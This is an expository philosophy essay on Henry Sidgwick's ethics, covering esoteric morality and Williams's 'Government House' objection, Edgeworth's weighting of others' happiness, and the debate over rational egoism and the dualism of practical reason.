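Sidgwick thought that people often promote general happiness better by acting from self-interest than from impartial benevolence. He observed that most people know their own needs better than anyone else's, have more opportunities to meet them, and work hardest for themselves. If everyone cared as much about other people's happiness as about their own, he thought, they would do less work and there would be less happiness overall. Affection for a few people also helps, since he expected those who tried to love everyone equally to feel little for anybody. Habit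 can also produce better results than calculation, because someone who tells the truth out of habit will not be tempted to exaggerate the benefits of a convenient lie.

Sidgwick answered an apparent puzzle about gratitude by pointing out that people usually have several motives at once. We value a kindness most when the giver expects nothing in return, yet it would be hard to stay friends with someone from whom we expected no gratitude. A man may want to help his friend enough to do it without any hope of return, and a vague trust that the friend will return the favour may still help to keep him generous. Utilitarians can welcome both motives, since together they lead to more help.

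An act can also be wrong by the utilitarian standard even though its motive is admirable. People often admire a man who gives up his own happiness for someone else, even when he loses more than the other person gains and so, by this standard, acts wrongly. Sidgwick doubted that we admire such sacrifices when the loss is obviously much greater than the gain. He suggested that in less obvious cases we may be admiring the man's disposition, which is unusually likely to do good on other occasions.

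People also need interests that have nothing to do with benevolence, such as truth or beauty. Sidgwick added that people work better when they concentrate on a limited aim. A chemist may forget about the general happiness while she works, but she has to think about it when her experiments begin to endanger her neighbours.

A motive strong enough to be useful will sometimes lead people to do the wrong thing. A father who loves his daughter may rescue her from a fire instead of two other children. If his choice leaves less happiness on the whole, Sidgwick must call it wrong, even if the world is better for having fathers who love their children this much. The two judgements are consistent because one is about an act and the other is about a disposition. Utilitarians may therefore have good reason to encourage feelings that they know will sometimes lead people to act wrongly.

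### Conclusions to keep from the public

Utilitarians may also have reason to encourage people to believe in rules that have exceptions. Sidgwick replied to Kant that an act may be right even if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it. He supported this with the comparison that an army might break a bridge by marching across it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to break it. Common sense accepts this in the case of celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, a utilitarian would have to call it the greatest of crimes, yet we think people are free to stay single because we know that enough others will marry.

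Sidgwick saw an important difference between justifying celibacy in this way and justifying a lie on the ground that enough other people will go on telling the truth. People will still want to marry after hearing that celibacy is permissible, but their feeling against lying would soon disappear if they all came to believe that anyone may lie when he likes. The liar relies on others to believe that lying is wrong for everyone, including him. He could not rely on this in a society of enlightened utilitarians, since he would have to expect others in his position to reason as he did.

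Sidgwick thought that such a lie could very rarely be justified in actual societies. But he concluded that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and that it may be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another. If someone can count on perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to a single friend. Sidgwick knew that most people think secrecy cannot make a bad act good. He was glad that they do, because disapproval deters only those who expect others to find out what they have done. So he thought that the doctrine about secrecy "should itself be kept comparatively secret", although he had published it. He added that it might be better if most people kept away from utilitarianism, since its calculations are so vague that they would often get them wrong.

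Moral disagreement about an act can also be useful. Sidgwick thought that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but that there would be too many rebellions if people did not strongly condemn rebels. A utilitarian might therefore join a justified rebellion and be content that his neighbours think it wicked. However, Sidgwick considered such disagreement a serious evil if it lasted, and expected utilitarians to try to end it in most cases. He suspected that when professions relaxed moral rules for their own members, they mostly did so for the members' convenience, so he expected utilitarians usually to insist on the rules.

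Sidgwick seems to have followed this reasoning in his own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he decided after his pamphlet on subscription that further open attacks on organised religion would not promote the general happiness, and he stopped making them. Peter Singer applied the same reasoning to world poverty in *One World* (2002), in a passage that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints. Some people worry that a very demanding morality will make people give up on morality altogether, and Singer replied that if this is true, we should advocate a less demanding one. People would still be wrong to give so little, but telling them so would not help the poor.

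### Williams's objection

The English philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The name suggests a small group of utilitarians who manage everyone else and promote moral beliefs they find useful but do not share. Williams thought this arrangement showed no respect for openness between members of a society. The comparison has some basis in Sidgwick's life. He served on Cambridge's Indian Civil Service Board and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, did not rise above the imperialist and racist attitudes of his time. This may explain why he found it easy to imagine an enlightened few, but it does not show that his argument is unsound.

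Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to admit that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea of morality that Kant, Rawls and several living philosophers have defended. But they think it also helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even though we disapprove of some of its implications. Suppose a nurse secretly breaks a hospital's rule about a scarce drug and saves a patient, and nobody is worse off or ever finds out. We may disapprove. A consequentialist can say that disapproving of such rule-breaking is useful, since most people who break these rules do harm, and that our disapproval is therefore poor evidence that this nurse acted wrongly.

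This is a reasonable account of how our feelings could mislead us. But a consequentialist could say the same about almost any case in which the theory seems to give the wrong answer, so the account cannot show that the theory is right. It also works better for the nurse than for Government House. Officials who conceal their principles from the public are likely to abuse their power, and nobody else can correct their mistakes. If people discover the deception, they will stop trusting them. A utilitarian has to count these risks, which will usually be enough to condemn the arrangement. Williams's supporters can answer that this is the wrong reason to condemn it. They think people have a complaint against rulers who deceive them in this way, even when the deception makes them happier. A consistent utilitarian has to deny this, unless allowing the complaint would do some good.

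### Edgeworth's fraction

Most people are neither completely selfish nor completely impartial. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, who admired Sidgwick, proposed a way to describe people in between. He measured happiness by its intensity, its duration and the number of people who enjoy it. His unit of intensity was the smallest increase a person can notice, and he admitted that he could not prove that all such units are equal. Pure utilitarianism counts everyone's units equally, while what he called impure utilitarianism counts other people's happiness at only a fraction of one's own.

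If we call this fraction *w*, an egoist has a *w* of 0 and a utilitarian a *w* of 1. Suppose that act A gives me 10 units of happiness and another person none, while act B gives me 4 and the other person 9. I value A at 10 and B at 4 + 9*w*. I will therefore choose B if 4 + 9*w* is greater than 10, that is, if *w* is greater than two thirds.

| *w* | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
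| 0 | 10 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | A |
| 2/3 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.3 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | B |

B produces more happiness in total, 13 units against 10, so it is the right act by Sidgwick's standard. Someone with a *w* of 0.7 will choose it, although he still cares more about himself than about the other person. But if B gave the other person only 7 units, it would still produce the larger total, 11, and he would value it at only 8.9 and choose A. In general, he chooses the wrong act when others would gain more than he would lose but less than about 1.4 times as much. A more selfish person chooses the wrong act in a wider range of cases.

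The fraction *w* does not measure how much happiness other people are capable of. Edgeworth thought that some beings get more pleasure than others from the same resources, just as some engines get more energy than others from the same fuel. He inferred that an equal distribution may not produce the most happiness. Baccini (2025) explains in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism and the happiness of Mr. Pongo* that Edgeworth took each individual's capacity for pleasure to depend on its place in the order of evolution. In the example, a difference in capacity would change the other person's 9 units but not *w*. Any pleasure I take in helping counts toward my own units, not theirs. If helping added 7 to my 4, B would be worth 11 to me, and even an egoist would choose it.

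A single number is too simple to describe most people, since a mother may care about her son as much as about herself and hardly at all about a stranger. But it helps keep the two obstacles apart. *w* can measure how much someone actually cares about others, which differs from person to person and which a good upbringing may raise. It can also measure how much he has reason to care, which is 1 according to Rational Benevolence and 0 according to rational egoism. A man who finds that his *w* is 0.3 in the first sense can predict that he will refuse to give up 6 units so that a stranger can have 9, but he still does not know whether refusing would be a mistake.

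## Why Sidgwick thought egoism reasonable, and whether it is

Sidgwick thought that a man who refuses to give up 6 units of his own happiness so that a stranger can have 9 may be making no mistake. He was equally convinced that the man ought to give them up. His case for egoism is shorter and more scattered than his case for utilitarianism. Much of it shows only that nobody can refute the egoist, which does not establish that the egoist is right.

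### What a rational egoist aims at

In Book I of the *Methods*, Sidgwick defines a rational egoist as someone who considers only the amount of pleasure and pain an act will bring him, and always seeks the greatest surplus of pleasure he can get. Pleasure here includes every kind of enjoyment, and an egoist should forgo one only if it would prevent a greater pleasure or bring too much pain. He may prefer poetry to push-pin, Bentham's example of a trivial game, if he enjoys poetry more, but he is no longer reasoning as an egoist if he prefers it because it is nobler, though less pleasant.

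Sidgwick first had to set aside several other doctrines also called egoism, because if the word covers them all, almost any moral system is a form of it. Hobbes built morality on self-preservation, but a man can preserve himself while giving up most of his pleasures. Spinoza thought that each mind strives to realise its own nature, which it does best by understanding the world. Sidgwick remarks that this is a philosopher's idea of self-realisation. A man of action or an artist would have a different one, and some moralists think we realise our truest selves by obeying conscience, however painful that is. Saying that an egoist seeks his own "good" is no clearer. The ancient Greeks all agreed that a rational man does this, but they disagreed about whether his good was pleasure or virtue.

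Rational egoism also differs from selfishness as people usually understand it. A selfish man disregards others, often to satisfy some passing impulse. The egoist's ruling motive is usually what Sidgwick, following Butler and Hutcheson, calls "calm" or "cool" self-love. This is a general desire for his own pleasure, which leads him to compare what he would get from following each of his impulses. A husband who shouts at his wife whenever he is tired is selfish, and if he ends up lonely, he is also a bad egoist. A good egoist may be kind and reliable. Sidgwick even allows that an egoist who believes God has promised happiness to those who obey certain commands can rely on those commands instead of working out his pleasures case by case.

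If the axiom of Prudence only forbids favouring one time over another, it requires much less than egoism does. To reach rational egoism, one has to add that I ought to seek my own good on the whole, that my good is happiness, and, hardest to defend, that nothing else bears on what I ought to do.

### What earlier moralists conceded

At the start of Book II, Sidgwick points out how many moralists accepted the principle of egoism, including some who were not egoists, but he offers no proof of it. Bentham thought it "right and proper" for each person to aim at his own greatest happiness. Butler allowed that on calm reflection we cannot justify even virtue to ourselves unless we believe it will make us happy, or at least not make us unhappy. Clarke insisted that virtue deserves to be chosen for its own sake, but admitted that it would not be reasonable to die for it if death ended every chance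 of benefiting from it. Sidgwick concluded that common sense takes self-interested acts to be reasonable on the face of it, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who recommends disinterested ones.

Butler and Clarke concede less than egoism. Butler allows that something other than a person's own happiness may justify a pursuit, as long as it does not make him unhappy. Clarke's remark concerns a man who loses everything by his virtue, and it leaves open whether accepting a smaller loss would be reasonable. Both also believed in a God who would ensure that nobody lost by doing right, so they gave up very little by making these concessions. Someone without that belief might withdraw the concession instead of concluding that virtue is sometimes unreasonable.

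### A proof that the egoist can decline

In Book IV, chapter ii, Sidgwick approaches the egoist as he does the believer in ordinary moral rules. He grants that the egoist's principle is partly right, then tries to show him that it needs a wider principle to complete it.

An example adapted from Skelton shows how this might work. Bloggs has some medicine and an illness that will cause him mild pain for a few months. Jones has the same illness in a much worse form. Bloggs might defend keeping the medicine by saying that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, or that his relief is a good thing. A utilitarian can then reply that Jones's relief is the same sort of good, and a greater one. Bloggs's relief is not a larger part of the good in the world because it is his, so his own principle gives him a reason to hand over the medicine.

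A more careful Bloggs says only that his own relief is what *he* ought to aim at. He makes no claim about how good it is from the point of view of the universe, so the utilitarian has no such claim to extend to Jones's relief. He can also agree that Jones ought to aim at Jones's relief. Sidgwick admits that nobody can prove to such a man that the difference between his own happiness and another's is not "for him all-important". The utilitarian can only point out the sanctions, the pleasures and pains that Bloggs can expect from keeping or breaking utilitarian rules. If this persuades him, he will help Jones as a means to his own happiness, which will still be his ultimate aim.

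### Moore's charge that egoism contradicts itself

Moore thought that the careful Bloggs was talking nonsense. In *Hedonism*, he asks what "my own good" could mean. If I get something good, its goodness cannot belong to me even if the thing does, just as a gold ring I own is gold for everybody. So "my own good" can only mean something good that I have, and my only reason to aim at it is that my having it is good. Everyone else then has as much reason to want me to have it. If my happiness is the only thing I ought ultimately to aim at, it must be the only good thing there is. The egoist makes this claim about each person's happiness, so he contradicts himself by holding that many different things are each the only good thing.

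Moore also complained that Sidgwick never defined phrases such as "for him all-important". Later in *Hedonism*, he considers four things someone might mean by calling happiness an end for one particular person. It might mean that he alone will possess it, that he will do the most good by aiming at it, that he desires it or thinks it good, or that it is fitting for him to aim at what will be his. Moore thinks none of these lets the egoist avoid the question of whether his happiness is good. If it is not, he has no reason to pursue it, and if it is, everyone has an equal reason to promote it, as far as they can without losing something better.

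Mackie (1976), in *Sidgwick's Pessimism*, defends Sidgwick by distinguishing two kinds of predicate. "Good", as Moore uses it, is a one-place predicate, which describes a thing by itself, as "round" does. "Good for" is a two-place predicate, which relates a thing to a person, as "mother of" relates one person to another. Many different women can each be somebody's only mother, and an egoist can likewise say, without contradiction, that each person's happiness is the only thing ultimately good for that person. The proof of utilitarianism works only if he also claims that his happiness is good in the one-place sense, which he need not do. Mackie concludes that Sidgwick was right on this point and Moore wrong.

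Moore had in effect assumed that all reasons are agent-neutral. Without this assumption, his dilemma fails, because Bloggs can say that his reason for taking the medicine is simply that it will stop his pain. Sidgwick also defined his terms more carefully than Moore suggests. He defined a person's own good as what that person ought to desire if only their own existence is to be considered, and universal good as what one ought to desire if one has an equal concern for all existence. These are consistent answers to different questions, but they give the egoist no positive support because they don't explain why he should consider only his own existence.

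### The distinction between persons

Sidgwick came to think that he owed his readers more of a justification. As Skelton reports, he admitted in 1889 that the early editions of the *Methods* had not given enough support to egoism. Sidgwick, in *Some fundamental ethical controversies*, an article for the journal *Mind*, begins his restatement with two convictions:

- I ought to sacrifice my own happiness if this will increase other people's happiness by more than it reduces mine.
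- It would be irrational to sacrifice any of my happiness unless I will at some time get an equivalent amount back.

Introspection, he reported, made both of these as clear and certain to him as it could make anything.

The article also contains an argument that Sidgwick later put into the concluding chapter of the *Methods*. According to common sense, one individual is really distinct from another. Sidgwick inferred that I am concerned with the quality of my own existence in a fundamentally important way in which I am not concerned with anyone else's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction is unimportant in deciding what it is ultimately rational for an individual to aim at.

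The word "concerned" could mean either that I do care more about my own life or that I ought to. Only the second meaning could support egoism, and David Phillips reads the argument that way. His reconstruction, which Skelton discusses, supplies the first two premises below. The remaining premises are needed to reach the second of Sidgwick's convictions.

1. Each individual is really and fundamentally distinct from every other.
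2. If so, I have a special reason to care about the quality of my own life, which I do not have in the case of other people's lives.
3. This reason is so strong that it is irrational for me to give up any of my own good without getting an equivalent back.
4. My good consists of happiness.
5. Therefore, it is irrational for me to give up any of my happiness without getting an equivalent back.

Even this conclusion is weaker than rational egoism. Suppose I can press either of two buttons at no cost to myself, and one of them will cure a stranger's headache. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still think I have a reason to press that button, but a rational egoist cannot, because he regards only his own pleasure and pain as important.

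The fourth premise is hedonism, which Sidgwick defended separately, and a critic who rejects it can restate the conclusion in terms of other goods. Few people would deny the first premise, but the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer did. He held that everything is ultimately a single blind Will, and that a virtuous man recognises that he and other people are really the same. If so, the egoist is making a factual mistake, since he has no separate self to favour. Shaver (2020), in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage*, suggests that Sidgwick had Schopenhauer in mind and was only defending something that egoism presupposes. Skelton also thinks this was the passage's main purpose. On their reading, the passage is easy to accept but gives nobody a reason to be an egoist.

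### Does a separate life give me special reasons?

Phillips finds the second premise self-evident. If I have a toothache, it hurts me and nobody else, and he asks how something that has this special effect on me could fail to affect my reasons. Shaver, in *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics*, points out that Sidgwick forbids us to infer what ought to be from what is, yet according to the premise, a plain fact about individuals entails a claim about what they ought to care about. Phillips regards the premise as normative in its own right. This seems a fair reply, because many moral principles connect a fact with a reason, such as "If someone is in pain, there is a reason to help." But such a principle still has to be self-evident or have some support, and repeating the fact it mentions doesn't support it or make it self-evident.

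Shaver imagines a sea of pleasures and pains that do not belong to separate individuals, whereas in our world each pain belongs to one particular creature. He asks why the fact that a pain is mine should give me a reason to prevent it beyond the reason I have to prevent pain anywhere. Answering "because it is mine" comes very close to asserting the conclusion.

Roger Crisp describes a case that might help Phillips. You must go through one of two doors, or you will get an extremely painful electric shock. Door A will give you a weaker but still significant shock. Door B will give you none, but a stranger out of sight will get a shock as bad as the one at A. Crisp thinks you clearly have a strong reason to choose B. Shaver does not share this intuition, though he accepts that the case may persuade people who do.

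The case is less decisive than it looks, because a utilitarian can agree that you have a strong reason to avoid your own shock and add that you have an equally strong reason to spare the stranger. The case supports special reasons only if B still seems more reasonable after counting the stranger's shock in full. Many people would probably say it does, but they would be relying on an intuition about the doors rather than an argument from the distinction between persons, which only makes such cases possible.

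Phillips's defence of the premise also depends on what is good for people. It works for pains, because I experience mine directly and you do not. But suppose that what is good for me is the satisfaction of my preferences, and that I want my children to do well after I die. I will not experience their success, so Phillips's defence gives me no special reason to care about it, which Shaver finds odd. Sidgwick could accept this result, since he was a hedonist. But he was supposed to have found a conflict between one's own good and everyone's that remains even if hedonism is false, and it would be awkward if the argument for egoism depended on hedonism.

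Shaver suspects that Sidgwick was making a weaker claim, that the distinction between persons permits more than one response, so the egoist and the utilitarian may each respond in their own way. Sidgwick wrote that nobody can disprove the practical importance of the distinction. He also granted that he could not show its importance to a utilitarian who refused to admit it, and he called the utilitarian's position tenable. Shaver's reading fits the cautious wording in both places, but it fits Sidgwick's second conviction less well. Sidgwick seems to have believed that uncompensated sacrifice is irrational, though his argument supports only the claim that one may refuse it.

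### From special concern to exclusive concern

The third premise is much stronger than the second, since it rules out giving up 1 unit of my own happiness even to bring a stranger 1,000. Brink (1992), in *Sidgwick and the rationale for rational egoism*, explains why Sidgwick might have believed it. Bloggs and Jones have separate lives, so Jones's relief cannot compensate Bloggs for the pain he will suffer without the medicine. On Brink's interpretation, Sidgwick assumes that a sacrifice is rational only if the person who makes it is compensated. Skelton objects that this principle presupposes separate persons but does not follow from their being separate. Everyone agrees that Bloggs gets nothing in return, but Sidgwick still needs a reason to think that helping is rational for Bloggs only if he does.

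I can also have a special reason to favour myself that is strong but limited. Phillips mentions a view, discussed by Shaver, that I should give my own happiness three times as much weight as anyone else's. I would then refuse to give up 6 units so that a stranger could have 9, but I ought to give them up if he could have 20. On Edgeworth's scale, this weighting is a fraction of one third. Someone who holds a view of this kind can accept the first two premises and reject the third.

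Skelton thinks the best argument for egoism starts from the axiom of Prudence and parallels the argument for utilitarianism. He now takes the axiom to state a duty to seek one's own good on the whole, though he used to think it said less. If good is happiness, I ought to seek my own happiness over my whole life. Sidgwick had argued that the rules of common-sense morality are not axioms, so they cannot compete with this duty, and the egoist may conclude that I ought to seek *only* my own happiness. But Sidgwick held that Rational Benevolence also passed his tests for an axiom. The egoist can reach this conclusion by leaving out Rational Benevolence, just as the utilitarian has to leave out the duty to seek one's own happiness, but neither can show that their axiom is the only one.

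Sidgwick's standards elsewhere also make exclusive concern for oneself hard to defend. He thought it arbitrary to ignore the happiness of animals, and he said he could not conceive of any plausible argument that a man must sacrifice his interests to his own state while neither he nor the state owes anything similar to the rest of mankind. Skelton asks why it is not equally arbitrary for a man to care only about himself. Sidgwick knew the objection and even conceded that egoism might be "arbitrary and without foundation in reason", but he did not give up egoism. An egoist can reply that he feels his own pains and does not feel his compatriots'. That is a real difference between himself and his nation, and it may justify giving his own pain extra weight, but it does not explain why a stranger's agony should count for nothing.

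Shaver develops the case against egoism in two other works. In *Rational egoism*, Shaver (1999) examines arguments for the view from Hobbes to Sidgwick and finds none of them cogent. In *The Decline of Egoism*, he is almost as severe on the philosophers who attacked egoism just after Sidgwick, but he defends their objection that facts other than my own interest can justify what I do and make it right. If I pull a child out of a pond, the obvious reason is that she would have drowned. A rational egoist has to say that this is no reason at all unless saving her is good for me. He could accept the objection and still count his own interest as one reason among others, but he would then no longer be a rational egoist in Sidgwick's sense.

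Sidgwick could give up all these arguments and rely on his second conviction alone. He could not prove benevolence to an egoist either, but accepted it because it seemed evident on reflection. This is consistent, but the conviction must then pass his test of agreement. Skelton points out that Kant recognised a duty to seek one's own happiness only as a part of the happiness of mankind. Since Sidgwick cited Kant as an authority for benevolence, he cannot easily discount Kant's disagreement about self-interest.

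### Why give up a pleasure today?

Sidgwick saw that philosophers had to ask why a person should look after himself, even if it may be common sense that nobody needs a reason to. If an egoist may ask why he should give up his happiness for the greater happiness of someone else, Sidgwick writes, it must be fair to ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future.

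Brink sorts theories of rationality by whether, on each theory, it matters who receives a benefit and when. Suppose I can choose between 3 units of happiness for myself today, 5 for myself next year, and 8 for a stranger next year, all of them certain.

| View | Whose happiness counts, and when | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Everyone's, at all times | 8 for the stranger |
| Rational egoism | Mine, at all times | 5 for me next year |
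| Concern for the present alone | Mine, now | 3 for me today |

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used this middle position against egoism. The egoist tells the utilitarian that we can reasonably refuse a sacrifice when the benefit will go to someone else. If that is a good reason, someone who lives for the moment seems to have a good reason to refuse a sacrifice when the benefit will come later. If the egoist replies that mere differences in time are irrelevant, the utilitarian will say the same about mere differences between people.

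The rival that Parfit took most seriously is the present-aim theory. According to this theory, as Skelton explains, each person should do whatever will best achieve his present aims. If today I most want to help the stranger, I should choose the 8 units for him, although an egoist would call this irrational. If I want to enjoy myself today and do not care about next year, I should take the 3.

The natural reply is that prudence involves no uncompensated sacrifice, because the person who gives up 3 units today will enjoy 5 next year, whereas Bloggs never enjoys Jones's relief. This difference is real, and it probably explains why most people find prudence so much easier to accept than self-sacrifice. But the reply assumes that later compensation is good enough. The present-aim theorist asks why it should not matter that I lose something now and get nothing back now.

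Sidgwick did not press his own question because he took it as common sense that people need no reasons for seeking their own interest. This is a weak answer from someone who thought that philosophers should tell people what they ought to think. He could add that the axiom of Prudence is self-evident, but a utilitarian could then appeal to Rational Benevolence, which Sidgwick found just as evident. He could also say that people's present desires often lead them astray, but Parfit allowed for this with a critical version of the present-aim theory, which disregards irrational aims. Skelton thinks Sidgwick can only insist that the arguments for this version are no better than his own. The burden of proof that Sidgwick placed on disinterested conduct in Book II therefore falls on prudence as well.

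### How much unity a life has

Sidgwick noticed that his question is harder to dismiss if Hume was right about the self. Hume held that the permanent "I" is a fiction, and that a person is only a connected series of experiences. Sidgwick asked why, in that case, one part of the series should be more concerned about another part of the same series than about any other series.

Parfit developed this into an argument that personal identity is less deep than egoism requires. He thought that a person's existence over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. A girl of fifteen has many psychological connections with the person she will be tomorrow, but far fewer with the woman of eighty she will become. We call the girl and the woman the same person, but Parfit thought that what matters is these connections, which come in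 degrees. The girl might then reasonably care less about the old woman's comfort than about her own next week. Rational egoism does not allow this, because it requires equal concern for every part of one's life.

Parfit supports the claim that identity is not what matters with one of his best-known cases. Surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a different body, and two people wake up with my memories and character. They cannot both be me, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be me. Yet I would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and it is hard to believe that a second success is as bad for me as death. If I care about what happens to both people, as most of us probably would, I care about someone who will not be me.

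An egoist can reply that little follows from this. Skelton remarks that even if a person is only a series of experiences, it is not clear why one part should refuse to make sacrifices for another. A friendship consists only of what two people do and feel, yet it gives them reasons to help each other. This reply supports ordinary prudence more than it supports egoism, because egoism requires as much concern for remote parts of a life as for near ones, even when the remote parts are only weakly connected to the present.

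The egoist could instead reject Hume's view and hold that each of us is, for example, a soul or a living body that lasts a whole lifetime. He would have to defend this theory on its merits and explain why being the same soul or body should matter so much, since a present-aim theorist can accept that I will exist next year and still ask why I should care about that now.

Skelton also considers the argument that we are more certain that we have reason to care about our future than we are of any theory of identity, so we could adopt whichever theory supports that certainty. He suggests that an egoist might borrow from Rawls, who thought that conclusions about personal identity do not favour one moral theory over another, because each theory can use a criterion of identity that suits it. Rawls is right that no account of identity entails egoism or utilitarianism. But people often care about their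 distant future partly because they believe that something deeper than memory and character connects them to it. If they stop believing this, they lose that reason for caring, whichever criterion they adopt.

Parfit's argument may weaken egoism without making anyone more impartial. A girl of fifteen is only loosely connected with the woman she will be at eighty, but she has no such connections with a stranger. She might spend the money she had been saving for her old age and still see no reason to give it away.

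## What exactly the dualism of practical reason claims

Sidgwick kept rational egoism despite the gaps in his case for it, and he kept impartial benevolence too. The conflict between them comes down to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. One always has most reason to promote universal happiness.
2. One always has most reason to promote one's own happiness.
3. The two sometimes require different acts.
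4. One cannot have most reason to do each of two incompatible acts.

In the earlier example, Bloggs has medicine that could relieve either his own mild illness or Jones's much worse one. Giving it to Jones would produce more total happiness, so by claim 1 Bloggs has most reason to give it away. But Bloggs would be happier if he kept it, so by claim 2 he has most reason to keep it. He cannot do both, and by claim 4 he cannot have most reason to do each. If we give up any one of the claims, the other three are consistent.

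Sidgwick accepted claim 1 because he found Rational Benevolence self-evident and took happiness to be the only good. He accepted claim 2 because he was convinced that it is irrational to give up any of one's happiness without getting an equivalent back. He thought we learn claim 3 from experience, since duty may require a soldier to die. He based claim 4 on his postulate that conflicting methods cannot all be correct. His reason, given in *A Supplement to the First Edition of the Methods of Ethics* (1877), was that common sense cannot accept conflicting principles. Claim 4 also seems to follow from what "most" means. A woman who has promised to be in two places at once may feel that she ought to keep each promise, but she cannot think that each is stronger than the other.

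A consistent egoist rejects claim 1, and Moore rejected claim 2 when he argued that egoism contradicts itself. Other responses to Sidgwick also differ in what they deny:

| Response | Claim denied |
|---|---|
| Doing one's duty always pays in the end, perhaps because God rewards it | 3 |
| Evolution explains why we believe in egoism, and so discredits it, but does not discredit benevolence | 2 |
| We have reasons of both kinds, and neither kind always outweighs the other | 1 and 2 |
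| Morality and self-interest have separate standards, and nothing ranks one above the other | 4 |

On the view that denies claim 4, "most reason" always means most reason of a certain kind, just as "the best player" may mean the best at chess or the best at tennis. Bloggs can then have most moral reason to give the medicine away and most self-interested reason to keep it.

### If nobody can remove the conflict

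At the end of the seventh edition, Sidgwick asks what would follow if we gave up hope of showing that duty and self-interest coincide. He thinks it would be reasonable to keep morality but abandon "the idea of rationalising it completely". In ordinary cases, where duty agrees with self-interest properly understood, practical reason would still move us decisively to do our duty. We would also still want people to follow rules that promote the general happiness, partly from self-interest and partly from sympathy and the feelings that education has given us. But in the rarer cases where we recognise a conflict, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would no longer move us either way, so the stronger of two groups of non-rational impulses would decide what we do.

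So if Bloggs pities Jones more than he dreads a few months of pain, he will hand over the medicine, and otherwise he will keep it. Neither choice is more rational. Skelton notes that a more basic rational standpoint might decide between them, but that Sidgwick did not think there was one.

Claims 1 and 2 each imply that Bloggs has more reason either to give the medicine away or to keep it, so anyone who says that he has no more reason to do one than the other has given up both claims. Sidgwick was describing someone who knows that the claims conflict but cannot tell which to reject.

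Such a person would still have some guidance. Suppose Bloggs could also leave the medicine in the sun until it spoiled. That would be worse for people in general than giving it to Jones, and worse for Bloggs than taking it himself. Both principles rule it out, so Bloggs can know that it would be irrational without knowing which principle is true.

This reasoning assumes that at least one of the principles is true, and Sidgwick's remarks make that uncertain. He says that a contradiction between our apparent intuitions would seem to show that practical reason's apparent insight is "after all illusory". If both intuitions are illusions, their agreement about ordinary cases gives Sidgwick no ground for saying that reason would still support our duty there. The contradiction proves only that they are not both true, so he could fairly claim that one of them may be true, but he gives no argument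 for this in the passage.

Hills (2009), in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason*, takes the dualism to be a very powerful argument that no theory of ethics is rationally required. If the argument works, nobody can show an egoist that he ought to accept morality, or a utilitarian that she ought to become an egoist. Hills describes Sidgwick as left with nothing but "universal scepticism", but Sidgwick uses this phrase in his last sentence as a warning. He says that if we accept some beliefs about nature only because our other beliefs would not be coherent without them, it will be hard to reject a similar assumption in ethics without becoming sceptical about everything.

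### The two endings

The first edition ends more dramatically. In its last paragraph, Sidgwick writes that our whole system of beliefs about what is reasonable in itself must fall unless we believe, though experience cannot verify it, that the world's seemingly imperfect moral order is really perfect. If we reject this belief, he says, we may still be able to understand the universe, but "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos", and the long effort to work out a perfect ideal of rational conduct was always bound to fail.

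Sidgwick cut most of this paragraph for the second edition. He explained in the preface that he had yielded as far as he could to strong objections but still thought the book would be incomplete without the chapter's main discussion. He was surprised at how much his view had perplexed even the critics who understood it. He had expected them to trace it to Butler, who held that we have a "manifest obligation" to obey both self-love and conscience.

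According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later endings are less bleak but do not differ in substance. This is right about the main argument. In the first edition (1874), Sidgwick already predicted chaos only if we reject the belief in a perfect moral order, a condition that is easy to miss when the famous line is read alone. He also wrote that if our intuitions contradict each other, they seem to have been "not really intuitions after all", which is close to calling them illusory. But the last section of that edition lacks both the reassurance that we need not abandon morality and the account of how impulses would settle the conflict. The later ending therefore gives a better idea of what living with the dualism would be like. It is also more guarded, since it closes with an open question about when we may accept a belief because we need it.

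In the first edition, Sidgwick admits that however hard it may be in practice to do one's duty at the cost of one's happiness, it often does not seem very difficult to decide for duty when we consider the question in the abstract. This fits poorly with the idea that the two principles are equally strong, and a utilitarian could take it as a sign that benevolence is the more evident one. Sidgwick could answer that he was describing a feeling, a disinterested dislike of a universe in which what is good for the individual differs from what is good for everyone. In the second preface, he also denies being more convinced of one principle than the other.

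### Can new facts remove a contradiction?

Sidgwick thought the contradiction would disappear if God made it in everyone's interest to do their duty. In *Hedonism*, Moore calls this a fallacy, because no change in the facts can make contradictory principles consistent. On Moore's reading, the egoist holds that one man's happiness is the sole good, while the utilitarian holds that everybody's happiness is the sole good. Divine rewards would ensure that the same conduct secured both, but they could not make both of them the *sole* good.

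Moore thought that Sidgwick had confused this contradiction with the much less important fact that I often cannot get the most pleasure for myself by producing the most pleasure overall. He saw that fact as just one more case in which we can achieve far less good than we can imagine. He says I should choose between my own pleasure and a stranger's on the same principle as I would choose between the pleasures of two strangers. An egoist will reply that this assumes the impartiality that egoists reject.

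Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, makes a similar objection without relying on Moore's account of goodness. If two principles are logically inconsistent, no God can make them consistent, however powerful and benevolent he is. Something that seemed self-evident to Sidgwick must therefore be false. Belief in a God who compensates us would only mean that it made no practical difference which principle we followed. It would also raise the new puzzle of why a benevolent God would allow a false moral principle to seem as certain as a true one.

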